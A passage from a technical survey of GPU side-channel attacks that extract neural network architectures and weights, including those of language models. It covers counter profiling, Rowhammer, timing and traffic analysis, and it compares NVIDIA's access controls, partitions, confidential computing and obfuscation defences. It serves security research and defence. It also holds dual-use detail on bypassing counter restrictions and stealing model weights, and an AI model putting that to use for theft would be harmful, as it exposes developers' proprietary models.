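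Researchers reported extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an EfficientNet image classifier. They had to know the architecture and the inputs, remove the cooler, and study an identical device first. Recording took ten days, and each weight then took about six minutes to calculate. The standard version of the network has around 5.3 million parameters, so calculating them all at this rate would take about 60 years on one GPU, although an attacker could divide the work among many.

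In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) continued this work and extracted all 288 weights of one small layer from a Jetson's tensor cores, the units that language models mainly use. They also pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B and, with 300,000 recordings, could detect whether a single weight was changing. Detecting a change is much easier than finding the weight's value, but the antenna needed no contact with the card.

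*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) used memory faults to recover some of a network's weight bits, then trained a substitute network to fit them. It relied on Rowhammer, an effect in which reading the same rows of a memory chip often enough can flip bits in a neighbouring row. Whether a bit flips depends on the bits above and below it, so a spy can infer the victim's data by watching its own. For ResNet-type networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the substitute classified more than 90% of test images correctly.

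The DeepSteal attacker also had to know the architecture, including the layer sizes, and have up to a tenth of the training data. In one test that used only the most significant bit of each weight, adversarial examples reduced the victim model's accuracy to 0.16%, about as low as an attacker with the complete model could get it.

Some attackers can read the weights directly. Anwar and colleagues describe *Hermes Attack* (2020) as recovering the whole model from unencrypted traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Rakin and colleagues don't consider this a side channel, because encrypting the traffic would stop it. Hu's attack recovers the architecture even from encrypted traffic, so a manufacturer that encrypts the weights on their way to the GPU may protect them but still expose the architecture.

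### What anyone can find out without a GPU

The argument against worrying about this side channel is that much of the information it reveals is already public. Developers who publish a model's weights normally also publish a configuration file with every dimension, so profiling ResNet-50 or Llama 2 reveals nothing about the design that an observer couldn't look up.

A model's outputs can also reveal its dimensions, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) demonstrated through commercial APIs. In its last step, a language model of width h multiplies h numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. There may be 32,000 scores or more, but they all come from the same h numbers. If h is 4,096 and an attacker collects the full scores for 5,000 prompts, only 4,096 of the sets will be linearly independent and the rest will be combinations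 of them, so the attacker can find the width by counting the independent sets.

In this way the researchers found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and recovered each model's last weight matrix, up to an unavoidable ambiguity, for less than $20. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The method needed more detail about the scores than a chat window displays. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, so it is now mainly of historical interest. For those models, it gave a more exact width than counting tiles would have, and it didn't require running a program on the victim's machine.

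Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, identified the software and GPU running a language model from only its prompts and responses. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the result, and different programs and chips add in different orders. In one example, the same model gave "Yes" a probability of 38% on one system and 56% on another, which changed its answer.

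The researchers tested 30 combinations of software and hardware with each of three small models. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words:

| What they identified | Random guessing | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program (four options) | 25% | 100% | 76% |
| Attention software (six options) | 17% | 100% | 46% |
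| GPU type (three options) | 33% | 100% | 58% |

At temperature 0, a system repeats its answers, so the classifier only has to match them to answers it has already seen, much as InferNet's classifiers did with profiles. The attacker must also know the model and run it on every candidate system, which Wimbauer and colleagues consider infeasible for proprietary systems such as OpenAI's.

These results describe the system that runs a model and reveal none of the model's layers. They could still help someone who has a GPU profile, because InferNet was much less accurate on a GPU it hadn't been trained on. An attacker who learned the GPU type from a few hundred prompts could collect training data on the same type.

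### When the base model is the secret

Anwar and colleagues accept that many architectures are public and argue that this makes identifying a model more useful. Most developers now adapt a known pre-trained model, so an attacker who identifies that model can get most of the weights from it and has less need to extract them.

This argument is strongest when the developer trains only the last layer. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* points out that the earlier, frozen layers keep exactly the weights of the published network. ResNet-50 has about 23.5 million parameters before its last layer, and a new last layer for ten classes adds 20,490. An attacker who identifies the right published version therefore has 99.9% of the weights. The remaining 0.1% contains what the network learned from the developer's own data, but the attacker can approximate it by training a last layer on the victim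 network's outputs.

Fine-tuning every layer of a model changes its weights, but they may stay close to the published ones. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a spy that reads a language model's weights from GPU memory after a Rowhammer attack. The spy then compares simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, with those of known models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B scored 0.99 against the original and no more than 0.29 against Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. These scores suggest that fine-tuning left the overall pattern of the weights largely intact, though they don't prove that the individual weights are similar.

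Horvath and colleagues make a related point in *Kraken* about LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. An attacker who knows the base model has only those matrices left to steal. In the Llama 2 7B example, a typical choice would be to add a pair of matrices, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, to each of two attention matrices in every block. That makes 4.2 million new weights, about 0.06% of the number in the model.

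Stealing the weights would still be very hard. The researchers estimate that their method would need up to 2⁴⁴ guesses per weight on the RTX 4090. BarraCUDA tested about 35,000 guesses in six minutes. At that rate, 2⁴⁴ guesses would take more than 5,000 years on a single GPU.

Identifying the base model from a GPU profile also helps an attacker only if he couldn't have identified it more easily. Some developers announce which base model they use. Wimbauer and colleagues cite methods that identify a language model from its responses, so anyone who sends the right questions to a public chatbot may be able to identify its base model. A GPU profile adds more when the target system outputs very little, as with a camera that only opens or closes a gate.

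### Who has most to lose

Manufacturers that sell devices containing a network of their own design are among the most exposed. A customer can profile or probe his own device for as long as he likes and use the results to attack all the others. If the network recognises road signs or faces, a better substitute model could help him cause errors that endanger people. Because the design is unpublished, the measurements also save him the most work.

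A developer of proprietary language models has rivals that can already make good models. They would be more interested in a design that halves the cost of serving users than in a way to fool an image classifier. The developer would lose something if they learned the design, but the loss would be limited because they would still have to train their own model. A smaller company that has adapted a public model and keeps its origin secret could lose more if someone identified that model, particularly if the company trained only a few layers.

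Developers who publish their weights lose almost nothing when a side channel reveals their architecture, since it is already public. Their users may still want to hide which network they use. If a bank builds its fraud filter on a public network, a fraudster who identifies the network can download it and use it to practise evading the filter.

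## 2024–2026: Who can read GPU counters now, and what restriction leaves open

A developer who wants to keep a model's architecture secret has to know who can measure the GPU the model runs on. NVIDIA closed the performance counters to ordinary users in 2019, and most of its later changes have given administrators more precise ways to grant exceptions. The company also offers stronger barriers, including hardware partitions and a protected mode meant to shut out even the machine's administrators.

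### NVIDIA's present rules

On Linux, root and users with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can read the counters. Since driver R565, users with CAP_PERFMON, a narrower privilege for performance monitoring, can read them too. An administrator can therefore let a colleague profile code without giving them control over much of the machine.

The rule also applies inside a container, which packages a program with its supporting software. According to NVIDIA's support page, an administrator must either allow access to the counters on the host machine or start the container with the necessary privilege. A user who is root only inside the container therefore still gets an error.

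Driver R610, which NVIDIA had documented by June 2026, splits access into three permissions:

| Permission | What a user may collect |
|---|---|
| profiler-context | Counters within one context |
| profiler-device | Counters within one context or for the whole GPU |
| trace-device | Hardware traces of the whole GPU |

Each permission corresponds to a file, and anyone who can read the file has the permission. An administrator can grant it to one person, a group or everybody.

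The permissions apply to the whole machine. If a developer has one GPU in a server to himself and shares another with colleagues, the administrator can't let him profile only the first. The permission covers every GPU he can already use, but it doesn't give him access to any others.

The older all-or-nothing setting still exists, and if it opens the counters to everyone, all users have full access whatever the three files allow. If it restricts the counters to administrators, the new permissions can still give other users access. The old setting's status flag doesn't show these exceptions, so an administrator who checks only that flag could wrongly conclude that nobody else has access. NVIDIA plans to remove the old setting in a future release.

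NVIDIA describes the three permissions only for Linux. On Windows, only administrators can read the counters by default, but an administrator can "accept the security risk and allow access to all users" (NVIDIA, *Manage GPU Performance Counters*).

On NVIDIA's embedded systems, someone must first enable profiler support in the device's system software, and then only root can use it. A manufacturer could leave this support off and stop customers from replacing the software. Customers then couldn't read the counters, but they could still get the memory and processor readings that Patwari's team used on a Jetson.

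### Would the 2018 spy qualify for the narrowest permission?

An administrator who grants the profiler-context permission on a shared GPU may be reopening the leak that led to the restriction. The permission covers only one context, which makes it look like the safest of the three to grant, but the 2018 spy read only its own counters. This is an inference from the documentation, not an experimental result.

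NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for Nsight Compute, its current kernel profiler, supports the inference. The tool can't exclude L2 cache and main-memory traffic from other contexts active on the same GPU. NVIDIA's older interface was supposed to attribute each value to the profiled context. A spy using the newer tool might therefore see some of the victim's traffic added to its own, which would be a more direct signal than extra cache misses. Three of the five kinds of counter that worked best in 2018 measured main-memory traffic or L2 cache misses.

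However, NVIDIA doesn't list which counters profiler-context covers, and it may withhold those that include other programs' traffic. The main 2018 experiment also used MPS, which Nsight Compute doesn't support. In the forum thread *Nsight compute profile run with nan value in multi-process service(MPS)*, a user who tried the two together got no valid number. A reply recommended another tool, which measures the whole GPU and would presumably need the broader profiler-device permission. The thread concerns driver 515, so R610 may behave differently.

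The spy would probably do better with time-slicing, which Wei's team used. The permission covers the whole machine, so an administrator who wants to avoid the risk would have to grant it only on machines where users don't share a GPU.

Wei's attack also exposed a gap in the rule. According to Kim and colleagues, the spy and the victim ran in separate virtual machines that shared a GPU, and Wei's team installed an unpatched driver in one of them. A customer who can replace the driver in their own virtual machine can remove any restriction that only this driver enforces. To prevent this, the operator has to enforce the restriction outside the customer's virtual machine, in software or hardware that the operator controls.

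### What operations staff can see

NVIDIA's rule doesn't restrict the people who run the machine, because R610 always gives root all three permissions and someone needs root access to install drivers and investigate faults.

Administrators of the host machine may not need a side channel. Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) that these administrators can freely read the GPU's control registers and memory unless the GPU is in its confidential mode. A dishonest administrator could copy the weights directly. Counters and telemetry are more useful to staff who can see the monitoring system but can't log in to the machines, and to anyone who later obtains the stored records.

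Those records can come from several tools. NVIDIA's command-line monitor, nvidia-smi, reports memory in use, power and temperature. NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software, DCGM, also reports how active the streaming multiprocessors are, which is more informative than the usual utilisation reading. But DCGM's figures can be unreliable. In the forum thread *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices*, a user reported impossible values on a partitioned A100.

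Technicians can also reach a server through its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists GPU temperature and performance counters among the information the controller normally provides. The paper calls this access "extremely powerful" and potentially catastrophic in the wrong hands.

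Some companies profile entire clusters continuously. In *MIG-Aware GPU Profiling in Zymtrace Is Now GA*, Ogbole, writing for the tool's vendor, advertises a profiler that records memory, utilisation and the activity of the matrix-multiplication units, and draws flame graphs, which are charts of the functions that took the most time. If the charts include kernel names, the operator would have much the same information that InferNet's classifiers use, for every program on the cluster.

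Even simple traffic readings can reveal a language model's size. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) measured traffic on the PCIe link. It peaked at 6 GB per second while the weights were loading and stayed low afterwards, because the weights remained in GPU memory. Loading a model with 8 billion two-byte weights would transfer 16 GB, which takes at least 2.7 seconds at that speed. An operator who records the bytes transferred every second could add them up and divide by the size of each weight to get the number of weights. This requires knowing the number format, since 16 GB could also hold 16 billion one-byte weights. The total doesn't reveal the number of layers or their widths.

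### Virtual GPUs

A customer with a virtual GPU may have root access in their virtual machine, but the operator controls the hypervisor, the software that runs all the virtual machines on the server.

According to NVIDIA's *Special Configurations*, a customer can use CUPTI's profiling features only if the operator enables them for that virtual machine. Activity tracing is on by default, so without profiling enabled, a customer can still record the names and durations of their own kernels, but not the hardware counters.

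An operator who wants to provide counters may be unable to. NVIDIA's (2026) release notes for its virtual GPU software list an open fault that has stopped CUDA profilers from collecting hardware metrics since version 15.2, though other traces work normally. The fault also blocks a spy that relies on those profilers, but NVIDIA may fix it.

These restrictions don't prevent a spy from timing its own work. Liu's probe identified networks in another virtual machine without reading any counters, although it did so on an Intel GPU with Intel's form of virtualisation.

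NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance* describes how the operator can monitor both the physical card and each virtual GPU from the hypervisor. The readings don't always separate customers correctly. In the forum thread *Nvidia-smi GPU metrics shows "combined" results when there are multiple vGPUs running*, a user describes running a load of about 50% in each of two virtual machines, for which the hypervisor's tool showed 94% and 0%. Nobody in the thread confirmed the cause, but someone trying to identify a network from such readings could easily confuse two customers' programs.

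### Hardware partitions

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, available on data-centre cards from the A100 onwards, divides a card into up to seven partitions. Each has its own processor cores, cache and memory, so programs in different partitions don't compete for most of the hardware that earlier attacks relied on.

A customer can profile his own partition if he has permission to read the counters, but he can't measure hardware that all the partitions share. A reply in the forum thread *Missing PCIe througput metric in nsys-report* explains that PCIe counters are unavailable from a partition because the hardware doesn't keep a separate count for each partition. If a customer could read the combined figure, he could subtract his own traffic and learn when other customers were loading a model.

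Partitions still share some hardware. NVIDIA's *Special Configurations* notes that all compute instances (groups of cores within a partition) on a GPU run at the same clock frequency. If heavy work in one partition lowered the frequency, programs in the others would slow down too, and a spy could time the change. This is only a possible leak, but Gu and colleagues mention other known problems with MIG's isolation. In tests on language models, Fu's spy detected nothing from a separate partition, whereas *Behind Bars* reportedly identified models across that boundary.

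MIG does not separate two programs within the same compute instance. NVIDIA says one program's work can then change the other's measurements of every hardware unit, not just the L2 cache and main memory. An operator who puts two customers in one compute instance would recreate the conditions for the 2018 attack.

MIG's main drawback is inflexibility. A program can't use idle cores or memory in a neighbouring partition, and a large language model may need the whole card anyway. MIG also doesn't reduce the operator's access. Ogbole's company advertises separate measurements for every partition, which would make it easier to tell customers apart.

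### Shutting out the administrator

Confidential computing is the only NVIDIA control designed to keep the operator out. The CPU encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine, and the protected environment also includes the GPU. NVIDIA introduced the feature with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and made it available to general customers in 2024.

In the full confidential mode, nobody can read the performance counters, not even the customer. Nertney and Mandakolathur say this is to prevent side-channel attacks. According to ACM Queue, a computing magazine, the hardware enforces the restriction, so replacing the driver wouldn't help an attacker as it helped Wei's team. Because developers still need to tune their programs, NVIDIA provides a second mode, CC DevTools, which keeps the encryption but lets the counters be read.

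The customer can check which mode is on before sending a model to the GPU. Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique secret key, from which it derives a second key to sign a report on its own state. Gu and colleagues found that the report contains 64 measurement records, such as firmware fingerprints. The customer's software compares these with reference values from NVIDIA. The report also shows whether CC DevTools is on, so a customer can refuse to load a secret model while the counters are readable.

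The full mode also restricts other routes to the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that technicians using the baseboard management controller can see only anonymous information about the card's health. They don't specify which readings this includes. If it includes power, an operator could still try the kind of identification that Arefin and Serwadda tested.

Gu and colleagues tested how much the host could read from an H100's control registers by reading the entire 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, about 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned non-zero values. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did. NVIDIA hasn't published what those registers contain, so the researchers couldn't rule out that some are useful to an attacker.

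### What still leaks from the protected mode

The researchers also examined the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, which passes through memory that the host can read. The driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but left most of the information about each call, such as its status, readable. An operator could use that information to track when the driver made calls.

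Transfer times also leaked some information. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the control processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took similar times, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer could distinguish small transfers from large ones. They recommended making all these transfers take the same time or adding random delays.

These findings concern how the driver manages the GPU, and the researchers didn't try to identify a network from them. Traffic from the CUDA software, which launches a network's kernels, matters more for that purpose. The researchers rated the security of this path as unknown because NVIDIA hasn't published the code, so it is uncertain whether an operator could count or time kernel launches in the confidential mode.

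Sources also disagree about whether the mode encrypts the GPU's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as encrypted there. But Gu and colleagues write that data must be unencrypted in GPU memory for the chip to process it, and Jain and colleagues say that the mode controls access to this memory without encrypting it. These two accounts are more detailed and more convincing. The difference matters only if an attacker can probe the chip package itself, an attack that NVIDIA excludes from its promised protections. Encryption also wouldn't prevent measurements of power or electromagnetic emissions, since these come from the computation.

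Confidential computing largely prevents other customers from spying through a shared GPU, because NVIDIA assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine. On eight-GPU Hopper servers, NVLink traffic remains unencrypted, and all the GPUs go to the same customer. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic. A malicious program inside the customer's own virtual machine could still measure how the model's work affects the timing of its own.

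The estimated slowdown from this protection varies with the hardware and software. Jain and colleagues cite a latency increase of about 10–20% and write that most language models run without it. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable loss of throughput. With protection, the larger of its two models also reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests.

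The performance overhead of confidential computing appears to be falling. On its newer Blackwell Ultra GPUs, NVIDIA measured "minimal" throughput overhead once a large Qwen model was running steadily. NVIDIA has an interest in that result, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* also reports that software and configuration changes removed most of the loss.

### Giving each customer a separate machine

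An operator can avoid most contention by giving each GPU to a single customer. The cost depends on how much of the GPU that customer uses. Four programs that each need a GPU 20% of the time could share one card, but separating them would take four cards, each idle 80% of the time. For a large language model, the extra cost may be close to zero because, as Jain and colleagues point out, such models are usually large enough to occupy whole machines already.

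Giving each customer a separate GPU doesn't always prevent these attacks. Dutta's team timed the cache of a neighbouring card over NVLink, and Zhang and colleagues exploited both timing and counters on the link. One of these counters gives the total bytes a GPU has received over all its links, so it can reveal traffic but not its source. To prevent this, the operator would have to give one customer all the linked GPUs, as NVIDIA does in Hopper's confidential mode.

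Separation doesn't stop the operator from measuring the entire machine, or a user from profiling a packaged program that he runs himself.

### Less precise readings

NVIDIA could also make measurements coarser or limit how often programs can take them. Rate and precision limits nearly eliminated one of the 2018 web attacks, but the researchers didn't test them on the neural network attack.

A spy could get around a coarser clock by averaging repeated measurements. Suppose the timestamps that Kim and colleagues used had a resolution of one millisecond instead of half a microsecond. A delay of 3.2 milliseconds would be recorded as 3 or 4, depending on when it started. If the starting points are random, about 80% of readings will be 3 and 20% will be 4, so the average is still 3.2. The standard deviation of one reading is 0.4 milliseconds, and averaging 100 readings reduces the standard error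 to 0.04 milliseconds.

A spy could collect those 100 readings over many training batches if it could match them to the same point in each batch. The coarser clock would make the attack slower and less reliable but would not remove the signal. It would protect a network better if that network handled only occasional requests.

A one-millisecond clock would also hinder ordinary programmers. The fully connected layer in the earlier example took about 0.15 milliseconds, so a programmer couldn't time it in a single run and would have to average over many runs, as the spy does.

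### Changing how the network runs

The controls so far restrict what an observer can measure. NeurObfuscator, a tool from Arizona State University, instead changes the measurements by altering how a network runs while preserving what it computes.

Skysong Innovations, which licenses the university's inventions, describes a set of adjustments that the tool can make to a network's code, its optimisation and the scheduling of its work. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the tool uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with a group of combinations, keeps the ones that disguise the network best, and mixes and alters them to produce the next group. The developer sets a limit on how much slower the network may become.

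With a limit of 2%, the tool reportedly made the image classifier ResNet-18 look like a network that differed by 44 layers. ResNet-18 has about 68 layers if normalisation, ReLU and addition are counted separately, as in DeepSniffer. If Skysong counts them the same way, an attacker would need to correct the equivalent of about 65% of the layer list. DeepSniffer's error rate for the undisguised ResNet34 was 4%.

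The tool can also disguise a layer's dimensions. In Skysong's example, a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels looked like one with 207 and 93, which would have 2.35 times as many weights at the same filter size. Doing that much extra work in every layer would slow a network by far more than 2%, so the tool probably succeeds more by distorting the attacker's estimates than by adding calculation.

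These promotional figures don't show how well the tool works against an attacker who has a copy of it. Such an attacker could disguise thousands of networks and train a model to recover the originals. Sun's team did something similar for the TVM compiler. NeurObfuscator may be harder to reverse, though, because its changes are meant to confuse an observer, while TVM's are meant to make networks faster.

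Unlike restricting access, the approach changes what the GPU does, so it could affect every observer, including an administrator with full access to the counters. But it offers no protection if that administrator can read the network's description from memory.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM makes a language model's weights harder to reassemble from a raw copy of GPU memory or from PCIe traffic, but it does not aim to hide the model's architecture. It assumes that the attacker already knows the architecture, partly because earlier work has shown that attackers can often infer it.

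The weights are vulnerable because serving software normally stores them in long, contiguous blocks of memory. An attacker who copies the memory can find where each matrix begins and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across separate 2 MB pages of GPU memory. It also fills unused PCIe capacity with harmless traffic, which slows any attempt to copy the memory over that link.

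For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, this reduced the share of address ranges with continuous physical pages from 91.4% to 2.4%. Jain and colleagues then tried to reassemble models from copied memory by grouping neighbouring pages and testing different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. They could recover 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but not even 64 MB in that time with it. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which an attacker could arrange in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders if none of the original neighbours stayed together.

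The researchers found no measurable slowdown in the model's individual steps. Rearranging the pages took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and they describe the overhead of doing this every 1,000 steps as negligible. The relative overhead depends on how long each step takes. If a step takes 20 milliseconds and the model has to pause for a 1.6-second rearrangement, 1,000 steps would take 21.6 seconds instead of 20, an increase of 8%. An operator could reduce this by rearranging the pages less often.

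CloakLM complements the other defences by protecting weights from someone outside the serving software, but it leaves the architecture as visible to a profiler as before. The GPU runs the same kernels for the same time and reads the same number of bytes, only from different physical addresses. Jain and colleagues also exclude attackers who control the operating system or the hypervisor, because such attackers could read the table that records where each page went.

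### The controls compared

The table shows how each control affects what the four observers can learn about an architecture. "Closed" means the control removes the observer's route, "reduced" means it weakens the route or leaves an alternative, and "untouched" means it makes little or no difference. Several entries are based on how a control works rather than on attacks tested against it.

| Control | Spy reading its own counters | User profiling a packaged program | Administrator | Program with only a clock |
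|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters for administrators only | Reduced: ordinary users get an error, but Wei's team installed an older driver | Reduced: NVIDIA blocks counters but has allowed activity traces since CUDA 10.2 | Untouched: root always has access | Untouched: Kim and colleagues needed no counters |
| Virtual GPU | Reduced: NVIDIA leaves counters off unless the operator enables them | Reduced: counters are off, but traces are on by default | Untouched: the hypervisor can monitor every virtual GPU | Untouched: Liu's probe worked between virtual machines, though on an Intel GPU |
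| MIG partitions | Reduced: cores, cache and memory are separate, but the clock frequency is shared | Untouched: traces still work, and only counters for shared hardware are missing | Untouched: Ogbole advertises measurements for each partition | Reduced: Fu's spy saw nothing, but *Behind Bars* reportedly identified models |
| Full confidential mode | Closed: the hardware disables counters, according to ACM Queue | Reduced: counters are off, but NVIDIA does not say that traces are | Reduced: Gu and colleagues still found readable call data and revealing transfer times | Reduced: other customers can't share the GPU, but programs in the same virtual machine can |
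| One customer per GPU | Reduced: Zhang and colleagues read counters for the link between GPUs | Untouched: he runs the network himself | Untouched: he can measure every GPU | Reduced: Dutta's spy timed a neighbouring GPU's cache |
| Coarser or slower readings | Reduced: limits worked against a web attack in 2018, but nobody tested them on the network attack | Reduced: he can run the program for longer to recover the totals | Untouched if he can change the limits | Reduced: averaging recovers repeated patterns |
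| NeurObfuscator | Reduced: the network disturbs the spy differently | Reduced: Skysong Innovations reports a 44-layer difference for ResNet-18 | Reduced: the counters record the disguised execution, but he may be able to read the memory | Probably reduced: the disguise also changes how long kernels run |
| CloakLM | Untouched: memory traffic keeps the same volume | Untouched: the kernels are the same | Untouched: Jain and colleagues assume that the host is trustworthy | Untouched: the researchers measured no change in the model's step times |
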